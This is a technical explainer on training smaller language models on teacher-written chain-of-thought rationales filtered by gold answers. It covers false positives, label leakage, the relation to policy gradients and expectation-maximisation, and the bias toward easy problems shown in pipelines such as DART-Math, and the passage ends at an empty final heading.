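# Training on chain-of-thought rationales from a stronger model, filtered by the correct answer: how it works and what it biases

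## Why models are trained on reasoning written by other models

Chain-of-thought distillation is a method for teaching a language model to reason. Developers ask a strong model to write out its reasoning on problems that already have recorded answers. They keep the reasoning that ends in the recorded answer and train a second model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce it. The method spread quickly after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used it in early 2025. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) describes distilling long reasoning from strong models as the main approach for small ones.

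### What a chain of thought is

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If it answers a question immediately, it has to do all its work within the few tokens of the answer. A chain of thought, also called a rationale or a trace, is the series of intermediate steps, written in ordinary language, that lead from the question to the answer.

The term "chain of thought" comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model whose prompt contained only questions and answers, without working, replied 27. When the example in the prompt showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

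The reasoning steps themselves seem to improve accuracy. When Wei and colleagues had models print a row of dots in place of the steps, or write the reasoning after the answer, accuracy stayed at about the level of direct answering. In 2022, models well below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and gained nothing from them. Much smaller models later learned to reason largely by training on rationales.

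### What fine-tuning does with a rationale

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to reproduce given example outputs token by token. For a problem x with rationale r and answer y, training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

−log P(r, y | x),

which is the sum, over every token of the rationale and the answer, of how improbable the model found that token given everything before it. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, this is the same loss that developers use in a model's original training on large amounts of text, except that they mask out the question, so that the model learns to write responses and not questions.

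The answer is only a few tokens at the end of what may be thousands, so nearly all the text the model learns to imitate is the rationale. The loss is computed the same way whether a step in that rationale is true or false.

### Plenty of answers, few rationales

Answers are easy to collect because exams and competitions publish them, and a multiple-choice answer is a single letter. Written-out reasoning takes more work. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) started with about 34,000 exam-style algebra problems with explanations, then paid crowdworkers to write some 70,000 more, each with its own rationale. It also checked samples of each worker's output by hand and watched for problems copied from the web.

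The rationales in that dataset average about 106 tokens. Lambert puts OpenThoughts3, an open reasoning dataset from 2025, at around 10 billion tokens. With 1.2 million examples, that is roughly 8,000 tokens each, and it is hard to imagine anyone paying people to write that much. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, considered it infeasible to hand-write a set of rationales for every interesting problem, even when rationales were much shorter. Fixed templates can produce rationales only where somebody already has a general solution or good rules of thumb.

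Cost is no longer the only argument for machine-written text. Lambert's judgement is that strong models now write better responses than most people can supply at scale, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems.

### Teachers, students and models that teach themselves

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original technique, the student learned to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible next tokens. This requires access to those probabilities, which companies often do not release, and is difficult when the two models split text into tokens differently. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) states that, for these reasons, most chain-of-thought distillation uses only the text that the teacher writes.

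Developers can also train a model on its own rationales, keeping only the ones that pass the filter. This needs no stronger model, but a problem that the model never solves contributes no training examples, so progress stops when the model stops solving new ones. A stronger teacher supplies examples for problems that the student cannot yet solve, which may be most of its advantage. Kajitsuka and colleagues compared two teachers on only the problems that both had solved, and concluded that the stronger teacher's benefit had come mainly from supplying more correct examples, and much less from reasoning better.

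Using a separate teacher creates a mismatch, because the student is trained to continue the teacher's text but in use has to continue its own, mistakes included. Lambert describes a remedy called on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token, and names Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models built with newer forms of distillation. Students also pick up the teacher's habits, such as the needlessly long reasoning that *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) reports.

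### The basic recipe, with an example

The method starts from a dataset of problems, each with an answer recorded as correct, called the gold label. The teacher writes a rationale and an answer for each problem, and a program compares the answer with the gold label. If they match, the developers keep the problem, rationale and answer as a training example. If they differ, the developers discard the attempt and may have the teacher try again. They then fine-tune the student on the examples they kept. Drawing several attempts and keeping those that match is a form of rejection sampling. In the notation of Kajitsuka and colleagues, the training set contains every triple (x, r̂, ŷ) for which ŷ = y, where the hats mark what the teacher wrote. This condition does not check the rationale r̂.

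In an invented problem, Mia buys 3 packs of 6 stickers and gives half of the stickers to her brother. How many does she keep? The gold label is 9, and the teacher model makes three attempts.

| Teacher's rationale | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 packs of 6 make 18 stickers. | 18 | Discard |
| 3 packs of 6 make 18 stickers. Half of 18 is 9. | 9 | Keep |
| The numbers are 3 and 6, and 3 + 6 = 9. | 9 | Keep |

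The rationale that adds 3 and 6 is a false positive because it reaches the gold label through wrong reasoning. It adds where it should multiply, and it leaves out the brother. The discarded rationale has better reasoning but stops one step short. Fine-tuning treats the two kept rationales alike, so the student learns partly to multiply and halve, and partly to add up whatever numbers are in the question.

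Two of these three attempts passed. The teacher's acceptance rate on the problem is the probability that any one attempt passes, and three attempts give only a rough estimate of it.

The teacher here worked answer-blind, with access to the problem but not the gold label. Developers may still give it task priors, which are information about the task beyond the problem itself, such as a few worked examples or a note that all answers are whole numbers. In answer-conditioned generation, they put the gold label, 9, in the prompt and ask for reasoning that reaches it. The teacher then produces a rationalisation, a justification of an answer already fixed. A phrase like "since the answer must be 9" in the rationalisation is label leakage, because the student won't be given the answers to new problems.

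The gold label can be wrong. If the person who compiled the dataset had forgotten the brother and recorded 18, the same procedure would have kept the unfinished rationale and thrown out the only sound one.

### From hand-written workings to open datasets

The 2017 algebra dataset dates from a period when people wrote the rationales. Its makers' program-learning system could not solve the task without modelling the rationale, because there were too many possible programs to search through. Later work trained models on intermediate computations called scratchpads, which *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2022 survey, treats as a forerunner of the chain of thought.

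Wei and colleagues then showed that a large model could write its own rationales when given eight hand-written examples in a prompt. This made rationales easy to obtain, but researchers still had to separate the good ones from the bad. The same year, Zelikman and colleagues did this by comparing each rationale's final answer with the recorded one, and repeatedly trained a model on its own rationales that reached the correct answer. By 2023, several groups were training small models on rationales written by large ones.

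Interest grew sharply in 2025, when developers released models that reason at length and show users the text. DeepSeek fine-tuned ordinary open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, roughly 600,000 of which involved reasoning. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek reported that the fine-tuned models did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. Imitating R1 was also simpler. Open projects followed within months. The table draws on that paper and on the OpenThoughts team's own account, *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025).

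| Dataset | Teacher | Examples | Check on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | about 17,000 | Rejection sampling |
| Bespoke-Stratos | DeepSeek-R1 | 16,700 | Exact match for mathematics, unit tests for code |
| OpenThoughts-114K | DeepSeek-R1 | 114,000 | Answer matching, unit tests for code |
| Open-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 350,000 | Verified traces |
| OpenThoughts3 | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | None |

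The largest of these has no answer check, which is a first sign that the check may not be necessary.

By 2026 the practice was routine enough to appear in a competition entry. *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026), a system for answering educational questions, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write reasoning for every item in its cleaned training set before a smaller model was fine-tuned. Other teams had begun to use correctness differently. The dataset in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) contains attempts by four models at each problem and favours groups in which most attempts are wrong. It is meant to train a model to combine several attempts, and a model given mostly correct ones could just follow the majority.

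### The assumption behind the filter

Zelikman and colleagues explicitly assumed that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to incorrect ones. Wei and colleagues found some early support for this when they read 50 solutions to school mathematics problems in which a large model had reached the right answer. Of these, 48 were sound and two were right by coincidence. This is reassuring, but it comes from one model and from problems with numerical answers, which are hard to reach by luck. The same researchers also read 50 solutions with wrong answers. A filter on the answer would have discarded all of these, although 46% were almost correct, spoiled by something like a calculator error or one missing step.

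The practice assumes that training on rationales with correct answers improves the student, not just that these rationales are better than the ones with wrong answers. This assumption can fail. Kajitsuka and colleagues fine-tuned students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics rationales that had all passed an answer check, and most of the students did worse on five mathematics benchmarks than they had before training. The results were mostly positive on 15 other reasoning tasks, which the researchers chose because the teachers outscored the students on them by more than 30 percentage points.

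Data that passed the same filter therefore harmed the student in one setting and helped it in another, and much of the difference seems to depend on what the student could already do. Kajitsuka and colleagues don't settle what caused the harm, but the possible causes they list include the student forgetting earlier knowledge and a poor fit between the teacher's style and the student's. The filter can't detect either, because it only compares the teacher's final answer with the correct one.

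## How a rationale is generated, checked and accepted

Before comparing the teacher's answer with the gold label, developers choose the teacher's instructions and how randomly to sample its output. Afterwards, they choose how often to retry, how many rationales to keep and what prompt to train the student on. These choices affect which problems reach the training set and which of the many possible rationales are included for each one.

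### The prompt and the attempt

The teacher has to produce both reasoning and an answer that a program can find. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), a project to train a model on economics problems, used one template for 1,800 questions. In this template, the teacher, QwQ-32B, put its reasoning between two tags and its final choice in a LaTeX box, which is typesetting code that is easy to search for. The project kept the 868 questions that QwQ-32B answered correctly.

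Other developers show the format by example. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) put step-by-step solutions to other problems before each new mathematics problem. Developers can also use several prompts to get more varied rationales. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), the teacher answered every question under six prompts that differed only in the style of reasoning they specified, such as breaking the question into parts or checking the result.

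The teacher picks each token of its attempt at random, according to probabilities that depend on a setting called temperature. At temperature t, a token that the teacher scores z has a probability proportional to exp(z/t), so a higher temperature spreads the choice more evenly across tokens. Singh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range for rejection sampling.

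At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so a second attempt at the same prompt repeats the first. Zelikman and colleagues generated their rationales this way. Low temperatures above zero reduce this repetition but don't eliminate it. *ContraPrompt* (2026), a method that improves prompts by studying failed and successful attempts, uses a temperature of 1.0 because retries at lower settings tended to repeat the failed reasoning in slightly different words.

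### Matching the answer

What counts as a match with the gold label depends on the task. For classification, an exact match is usually enough once both labels are in a standard form. In mathematics, the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5, so developers use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. Code needs another approach because many different programs can be correct. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) accepted a program only if it passed every held-out test.

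Some checks give partial credit to answers that are nearly right. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on a model for robots, scores an estimated distance or size by its relative error. An estimate that is 10% off gets 0.8 out of 1, and one that is 50% off gets 0. An answer passes if its score reaches a threshold set for that type of task.

Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025), in *Aryabhata*, combined several checks for a model aimed at India's engineering entrance exam. They accepted an answer if it matched the correct one exactly or if algebra software found the two equivalent. Failing that, they compared option letters, and as a last resort asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, whether the two answers agreed. Judge models make mistakes, but strict rules can also fail, since a program that doesn't recognise 0.5 as 1/2 will discard sound rationales and make the problem look harder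 than it is. The acceptance rate therefore depends on the matching rule as well as on the teacher and the prompt.

### What developers tell the teacher

Task priors can reveal very little about the answer or nearly all of it. The table lists priors that developers could add to the teacher's prompt, from least to most revealing, for an invented dataset of messages to a company, each labelled "complaint" or "not a complaint".

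| Added to the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The teacher sees only the message |
| Label definition | A complaint asks the company to put something right |
| Guideline | Count sarcastic praise as a complaint |
| Base rate | About one message in ten is a complaint |
| Hint about this message | A manager has already apologised to this customer |
| Gold label | This message is a complaint |

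Definitions and guidelines apply to every message, and a person doing the job would normally have them. A base rate also applies to every message, but it favours one answer before the teacher has read the message. A teacher told that complaints are rare will tend to answer "not a complaint" when a message is ambiguous. The filter then accepts a larger share of its rationales for ordinary messages and a smaller share for complaints, so fewer complaints reach the training set.

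*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses guidelines. Its developers first learned a set of rules for a classification task and put them in the teacher's prompt along with each text. The teacher had up to four attempts per text. The developers kept the first rationale whose label was correct and excluded any text that the teacher got wrong four times. The student then learned to produce the reasoning and the label from the text alone. To correct for unequal label frequencies, the developers repeated examples of the rarer labels in the student's training data.

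*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini each question with its correct answer and asked for a short summary of the steps between them. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) also gave the teacher the correct label, but barred it from writing "yes", "no", "true", "false" or their synonyms in the explanation. When the teacher has seen the label, a matching final answer is weak evidence of good reasoning, because the teacher can copy the label.

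Developers usually remove the extra material from the prompt before training. Zelikman and colleagues removed the hint that contained the answer, and *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) trained its student on the patient's case without the diagnosis that the teacher had seen. Singh and colleagues, however, left their worked examples in the training prompt. *Beyond the Answer* tested an answer-conditioned method for comparison and removed the hint from the prompt, but some of the rationales still mentioned the provided answer.

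Once the help is removed, the student has to write the teacher's rationale from the problem alone. It can learn to do this if the help was a general rule, because the same rule shapes thousands of examples. If the help was a fact about one message, such as the manager's apology, the student can't work out such facts for the next message and at best learns to guess them.

### How many attempts to make

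Developers either make a fixed number of attempts at every problem and keep those that match the correct answer, or retry each problem until an attempt matches. Singh and colleagues made 32 attempts at each mathematics problem and 64 at each coding problem. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 attempts or more. Stopping at the first match saves work on easy problems, but retries need a cap because the teacher may never solve some problems. *CEDAR-GRPO*, whose teacher saw the gold answer, allowed up to six retries.

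The average cost of retrying is easy to work out if the attempts are independent and each has acceptance rate a. Let m be the average number of attempts needed to get a match. The first attempt always happens. With probability 1 − a it fails, and the developers are back where they started. So

m = 1 + (1 − a)m, which gives m = 1/a.

A problem that the teacher solves half the time takes two attempts on average, and one that it solves 1% of the time takes 100. If each attempt has probability a of matching the correct answer, the chance of at least one match in N attempts is 1 − (1 − a)^N. At an acceptance rate of 10% and a cap of four attempts, this is about 34%, so roughly two thirds of such problems contribute no rationales.

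Acceptance rates vary from problem to problem, so calculating from the average rate underestimates the number of attempts needed. Suppose the teacher passes 90% of the time on half the problems and 10% on the rest. The average rate is 50%, which suggests two attempts per problem. The true average is about 5.6, because each problem in the harder half needs ten attempts on average.

The 1/a formula also requires every attempt to start from the same prompt, but some pipelines add feedback after a failed attempt. In *ReTeach* (2026), the model rereads its failed attempts, writes down what may have gone wrong and tries again, until a checker accepts the answer or a set number of rounds runs out. *ContraPrompt* adds a note about the previous failure to the prompt. Feedback may raise the acceptance rate from one attempt to the next, but it also reveals something about the label. For example, telling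 the model that its last answer to a yes-or-no question was wrong gives away the right answer.

Developers then decide how many accepted rationales to keep. Making the same number of attempts at every problem produces far more accepted rationales for easy problems, so Singh and colleagues kept at most ten per problem. If developers have a quality score and not just a pass or fail, they can keep the best attempts at each problem or the best across all problems. Lambert gives an example with five prompts where choosing the top five attempts overall takes two from one prompt and none from another.

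### Which rationales get through

Let P(r | x) be the probability that the teacher writes rationale r, answer included, for problem x. Suppose r ends in the gold label. It can be the first accepted rationale by appearing on the first attempt, or on the second after one failure, and so on. Adding up these chances gives

P(r | x) + (1 − a)P(r | x) + (1 − a)²P(r | x) + … = P(r | x)/a.

Accepted rationales follow the teacher's own distribution, conditional on reaching the gold label. The filter multiplies the probability of every rationale that passes by the same number, 1/a, where a is the probability that a sampled rationale passes. It therefore doesn't favour good reasoning over bad among the rationales that pass.

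In the sticker problem, suppose the teacher multiplies and halves on 30% of attempts, adds 3 and 6 on 10%, and misses the gold label on the other 60%. The filter accepts 40% of attempts, and of those rationales, 75% are sound and 25% are false positives, the same three-to-one ratio as before filtering. More attempts would produce more rationales in the same proportions.

### The filter as a reward

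When a model trains on its own rationales, filtering them by the answer is closely related to reinforcement learning. Give each attempt a reward R(r) of 1 if it matches the gold label and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward on a problem is then the acceptance rate:

a = Σ P(r | x) R(r), summed over all possible rationales.

To raise a, training follows its gradient, written ∇a, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters increases a fastest. For any probability P, calculus gives ∇P = P ∇log P, and therefore

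∇a = Σ P(r | x) R(r) ∇log P(r | x).

This is a policy gradient, the basic tool of reinforcement learning on text. It averages over the model's own attempts, and the term ∇log P(r | x) is the update that supervised fine-tuning makes on rationale r. A failed attempt has a reward of 0, so it drops out of the sum as if it had been discarded. Zelikman and colleagues described their method as an approximation to this. It was approximate because they always took the model's top-scoring tokens and made many updates on one batch of rationales while the model was changing.

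How much a problem counts in training depends on whether developers divide the sum of the updates from its accepted rationales by the number of attempts or by the number of accepted rationales. Dividing by attempts estimates ∇a, the gradient of the acceptance rate. Dividing by accepted rationales approximates ∇log a, which equals ∇a/a, so a problem with a 1% acceptance rate gets 100 times as much weight as it would under ∇a. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues used this difference in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) to argue that a model trained on ∇a may stop improving on questions it can't yet solve, because they hardly affect its updates.

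The stopping rule matters here too, as Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed. Sampling until a set number of attempts match, and averaging their updates, follows the gradient of log a exactly. With a fixed number of attempts N, the average over the accepted ones follows the gradient of

−[(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2 + … + (1 − a)^N/N].

For N = 1 this is a − 1, so training simply raises a. As N grows, it approaches log a. More attempts therefore change the training objective as well as reducing the noise.

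Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm is the better target. Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer it, since a sufficiently flexible model reaches its best value under either target by solving every problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later tested it by dividing by the number of successes, which did better than standard reinforcement learning methods on every model and task tried. A real model has limited capacity and training time, so the order in which it learns problems can matter even when the ideal end point is the same. But these experiments used fresh attempts from the model in training, so they don't show how the weighting affects a student that copies a fixed set of rationales from a teacher.

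### Rationales as missing data

The procedure can also be seen as expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. Here the rationale is the hidden variable, because the dataset records only the problem and the answer. Expectation-maximisation alternates between estimating the hidden values from what is known and refitting the model as if those estimates were data. Sampling attempts and keeping those whose answers match the gold label serves as the estimating step because, as shown above, the kept rationales follow the model's distribution given that label. The refitting step is supervised fine-tuning.

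Singh and colleagues built their method, ReST-EM, on this idea. In each round, the latest model generated solutions, a program filtered them, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on what was left. The larger of two PaLM 2 models gained 6.3 percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the smaller gained 5.9. Repeating the cycle helped on MATH. The model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. In coding, most of the gain came in the first round and further rounds made the model worse, probably because it was overfitting a training set of only 2,342 problems.

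The argument behind ReST-EM also says something about separate teachers. Let Q be any distribution over rationales that end in the gold label y, such as the teacher's accepted ones. Then for a student with distribution P,

log P(y | x) ≥ average of log P(r | x) over rationales drawn from Q + entropy of Q.

The entropy measures how varied the teacher's rationales are, and training the student doesn't change it. Fine-tuning raises the other term on the right, which raises a lower bound on the student's chance of answering correctly. The gap between this bound and the true value depends on how much the teacher's accepted rationales differ from the correct ones the student would write. If they differ a lot, the bound is well below the true value, and the student can get better at imitating the teacher without getting better at solving the problems. This fits the suggestion by Kajitsuka and colleagues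 that a mismatch in style may be one reason correct rationales sometimes harm a student.

Phan and colleagues also treated the rationale as a hidden variable but sampled it differently. Their method, TRICE, stores one rationale for each problem. Each time a problem comes up in training, the model makes one new attempt. If the answer matches the gold label, the new rationale replaces the stored one; otherwise the old one stays. The model then trains on the stored rationale if its answer is correct. A hard problem that the model has solved once therefore keeps contributing to training, whereas ordinary rejection sampling would skip it in every round without a match. But an old rationale may no longer resemble what the current model would write.

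The fuller version of TRICE also learns from failures. It subtracts a fraction of the update that each new attempt would produce, with the fraction roughly equal to the model's average acceptance rate. After a failure, this makes the failed rationale less likely. After a success, it shrinks the update, which is less needed. The subtraction makes updates less noisy without changing the average direction of training.

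Phan and colleagues tuned a learned prompt for a mid-sized PaLM 2 model without changing its weights. Across 27 varied reasoning tasks, TRICE reached 72.8% accuracy, against 64.6% for plain rejection sampling and 62.0% for the method of Zelikman and colleagues. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, however, rejection sampling was the most accurate, at 77.9%, against 74.7% for TRICE and 53.5% for Zelikman's method. TRICE did worse than rejection sampling there even though it found a correct rationale for almost 99% of the training problems.

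### Two pipelines from start to finish

Rastogi and colleagues began with about 250,000 exam questions owned by PhysicsWallah, an Indian education company. They removed questions that needed a diagram and deleted the answer options from the rest, which also prevents a model from getting the correct answer by guessing a letter. About 130,000 questions remained. They used the same model as teacher and student, a weighted average of three existing 7-billion-parameter mathematics models. The teacher attempted each question four times.

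| Matches out of four | Questions | Accepted rationales | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,470 | 0 | Reinforcement learning only |
| 1 | 9,647 | 9,647 | Fine-tuning |
| 2 | 9,066 | 18,132 | Fine-tuning |
| 3 | 12,643 | 37,929 | Fine-tuning |
| 4 | 67,247 | 268,988 | 10% sampled for fine-tuning |

Rastogi and colleagues report about 350,000 rationales for about 100,000 questions, though the rows of their table add up to 334,696 rationales for 98,603 questions. They trained on far fewer because they sampled only a tenth of the group of questions that the model always solved. If that means a tenth of the group's rationales, about 93,000 were left. Fine-tuning started with the easiest questions and moved to harder ones.

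About 64% of all attempts passed. If every question had that acceptance rate, all four attempts would have failed on only about 2,100 questions, but they failed on 31,470. The model solved most questions nearly every time or almost never, so a few more attempts would probably have recovered only some of the missing ones. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, by contrast, an attempt only had to produce a valid, non-empty rationale. The first attempt succeeded on 72% of examples and the second on 65% of the rest, so most of the failures there were probably due to chance, and retrying worked well.

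*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes a more recent pipeline with more filters. Tencent's developers first used reinforcement learning to turn an early version of the model into a strong reasoner, which then served as the teacher. It made four attempts at each query, and the developers checked each answer against the threshold for its task. They also had a language model score the reasoning for coherence, repetition and whether its steps were based on the image. They favoured queries on which the four attempts agreed, because agreement suggested that a correct answer wasn't a lucky guess. The attempts agree most often on queries with a high acceptance rate, so this last filter also favours easy queries.

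About a million rationales passed. The developers fine-tuned the pre-trained model on them, mixed with examples that had only direct answers. They did not continue training the teacher because reinforcement learning had narrowed its range of behaviour. They ran the cycle once and found that sufficient.

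## Why easy problems are over-represented

Many pipelines sample the same number of attempts from the teacher for every problem. Easy problems end up over-represented in the training set because more of the teacher's attempts at them reach the correct answer and pass the filter.

### Equal attempts, unequal shares

Suppose the teacher makes N attempts at each problem and the developers keep every rationale that matches the gold label. A problem with acceptance rate a then contributes Na accepted rationales on average. Its expected share of the training set is roughly

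Na / (sum of Na over all problems) = a / (sum of a over all problems).

N cancels, so extra attempts make the dataset bigger without changing the mix.

More attempts make a problem more likely to appear at all, since the chance of at least one accepted rationale is 1 − (1 − a)^N. The average of this chance over a dataset is the expected coverage, the share of problems expected to have at least one accepted rationale. The table shows both quantities for an invented dataset with three acceptance rates, each applying to a third of the problems.

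| Acceptance rate | Accepted per problem, N = 10 | Share of training set | Coverage, N = 10 | Coverage, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 74% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 2% | 18% | 87% |

The hardest third of the problems supplies about 2% of the examples. Going from 10 attempts per problem to 100 raises the fraction of these problems with at least one passing rationale from 18% to 87%, but their share of the examples stays at 2%. A cap on the rationales kept per problem, like the one Singh and colleagues used, reduces the bias. If developers make ten attempts and keep at most one rationale per problem, the easiest, middle and hardest thirds supply about 46%, 45% and 8% of the examples. Hard problems are still scarce because most of them have no passing rationale after ten attempts.

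Rastogi and colleagues' exam questions show the same effect in real data. Questions that the model solved on all four attempts were 52% of the total but supplied 80% of the accepted rationales. *TIRE* (2026), which describes a dataset of generated physics problems, allows only one complete attempt per problem. Its filter therefore removes whole problems, most often the hard ones, rather than choosing between rationales for the same problem.

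Coverage of a whole dataset can rise slowly even though each problem's chance of failure shrinks exponentially with more attempts. If acceptance rates (a) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing all N attempts, (1 − a)^N, is 1/(N + 1). Nine attempts then leave 10% of problems without a rationale, and 99 attempts leave 1%. If every problem had an acceptance rate of 50%, ten attempts would leave only 0.1%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that if the density of problems near a = 0 is proportional to a^(b − 1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to N^(−b). When b is one half, four times as many attempts only halve the number of unsolved problems. The researchers found tails of this kind when Pythia, an older family of models, attempted 128 competition problems.

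### The hardest problems in MetaMathQA

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the bias in MetaMathQA, which was then one of the most effective open datasets for teaching mathematics. The paper examined the part of the dataset in which GPT-3.5 had written new solutions to the training problems of MATH. People had already graded the difficulty of these problems from Level 1 to Level 5, so easy and hard problems could be compared without relying on a model's failures to tell them apart.

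Level 5 was the largest group in the original problem set, but 51.1% of its problems had no accepted rationale, and it supplied only 10.5% of the samples. This shortfall is hard to see from the dataset's overall coverage of 82.8%. Tong and colleagues found the bias less pronounced on GSM8K, where most problems are easy enough to get some correct solutions.

The next table gives coverage of the MATH training problems by level. The middle column is the researchers' own dataset, made by ordinary rejection sampling, and the last column shows the result of their remedies.

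| Level | MetaMathQA | Ordinary rejection sampling | DART-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 95.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 89.8% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 48.9% | 62.9% | 99.1% |

### Setting the number of accepted rationales

Tong and colleagues fixed the number of accepted rationales in advance and let the number of attempts vary. Their teacher was DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small open model specialised in mathematics. Given more than 100 attempts at each of 500 competition problems, it had solved about 90% of them at least once, which suggested that repeated attempts would eventually produce correct answers to most problems.

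DART-Math tested two targets for the number of accepted rationales per problem. For the Uniform dataset, the teacher kept trying each problem until it had 40. For Prop2Diff, short for "proportional to difficulty", the target rose in proportion to the teacher's failure rate on the problem, up to 192 for the hardest, with at least one rationale for every problem. The Prop2Diff dataset averaged 107 rationales per Level 5 problem and 14 per Level 1 problem. Each dataset had about 590,000 examples, drawn from the training problems of MATH and GSM8K.

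At an acceptance rate of a, each accepted rationale takes 1/a attempts on average. At 2%, 40 accepted rationales take about 2,000 attempts, and 188, roughly the Prop2Diff target, take about 9,400. The researchers therefore had to cap the attempts per problem and keep whatever had passed by then. With a cap of 2,048, over 90% of problems reached the Uniform target, after around 5 million attempts in total. Prop2Diff needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million attempts to match that percentage. For the final datasets, the researchers made about 150 million attempts, which took the equivalent of 160 days on one A100 graphics processor, and over 95% of problems reached their targets. They suspected that 85% or 90% would have worked nearly as well with much less computation.

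They then fine-tuned four student models on each dataset and on a dataset of the same size from ordinary rejection sampling. The scores are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Ordinary | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

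The teacher, the problems and the dataset size were the same in this comparison, so the difference should come from the mix. Prop2Diff raised the two weakest students' MATH scores by almost 7 percentage points, but it lowered all four students' scores on the easier GSM8K by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

The stronger students gained only about a point on average. Tong and colleagues suggested that these models had already learned most of what they could from the problems, so that new problems would help them more than new solutions to old ones. If so, rebalancing the same problems may help today's students even less, because they start from a much higher level.

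When the researchers made sure the ordinary dataset had at least one rationale for every problem, results on MATH barely improved. The same guarantee in small versions of the Prop2Diff dataset raised accuracy on GSM8K, whose problems are easier, by about 8 points. The student models seem to have needed many examples of the hard problems and very few of the easy ones.

### Retrying only the unsolved problems

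An approach that uses less compute is to stop working on a problem once it has been solved and use the remaining attempts on the rest. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with several rounds. A model attempts every problem a few times, and the developers keep the correct rationales. They then set aside the problems with at least one success and give the others more attempts. In the paper's example, the model gets 2 attempts per problem in the first round, 10 in the second and 100 in the third.

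Applied to the three kinds of problems in the invented dataset above, this schedule has the following average results.

| Acceptance rate | Attempts per problem | Accepted per problem | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 31% |
| 30% | 8.3 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 2% | 90.1 | 1.8 | 29% |

The shares are now close to equal, and coverage of the hardest third is about 90%. But that third uses 90% of all the attempts. A problem that the teacher can never solve uses all 112 of its attempts and adds nothing to the training set.

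A schedule like this doesn't always remove the bias. Tong and colleagues re-created two earlier methods, ToRA and MARIO, which also gave unsolved problems extra attempts but kept only a few rationales for each. The ToRA version still averaged 5.0 rationales per Level 1 problem and 3.8 per Level 5 problem.

Liu and colleagues' results are weak evidence for the method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its own long rationales, with and without extra data from the repeated rounds. The extra data raised accuracy on MATH500, a sample of competition problems, from 75.4% to 76.0%, but lowered it on AIME24, a harder competition, from 16.7% to 13.3%. They did not compare the method with an equal number of attempts per problem, so the schedule may not have caused even the small gain on MATH500. The same model fine-tuned on 15,000 rationales from a stronger teacher reached 84.2% on MATH500 and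 26.7% on AIME24.

The bias does more harm to models that train repeatedly on their own rationales, because each round's accepted rationales shape the model that attempts the next round. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) attributed such models' small gains on familiar kinds of tests, and in some cases declines, to the loss of hard problems. Its experiments compared 8 attempts per problem with a brute-force version that made 64 or 128 attempts at each hard problem. Guiding the model through the hard problems did better than brute force and used attempts more efficiently.

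### Choosing attempts to reduce noise

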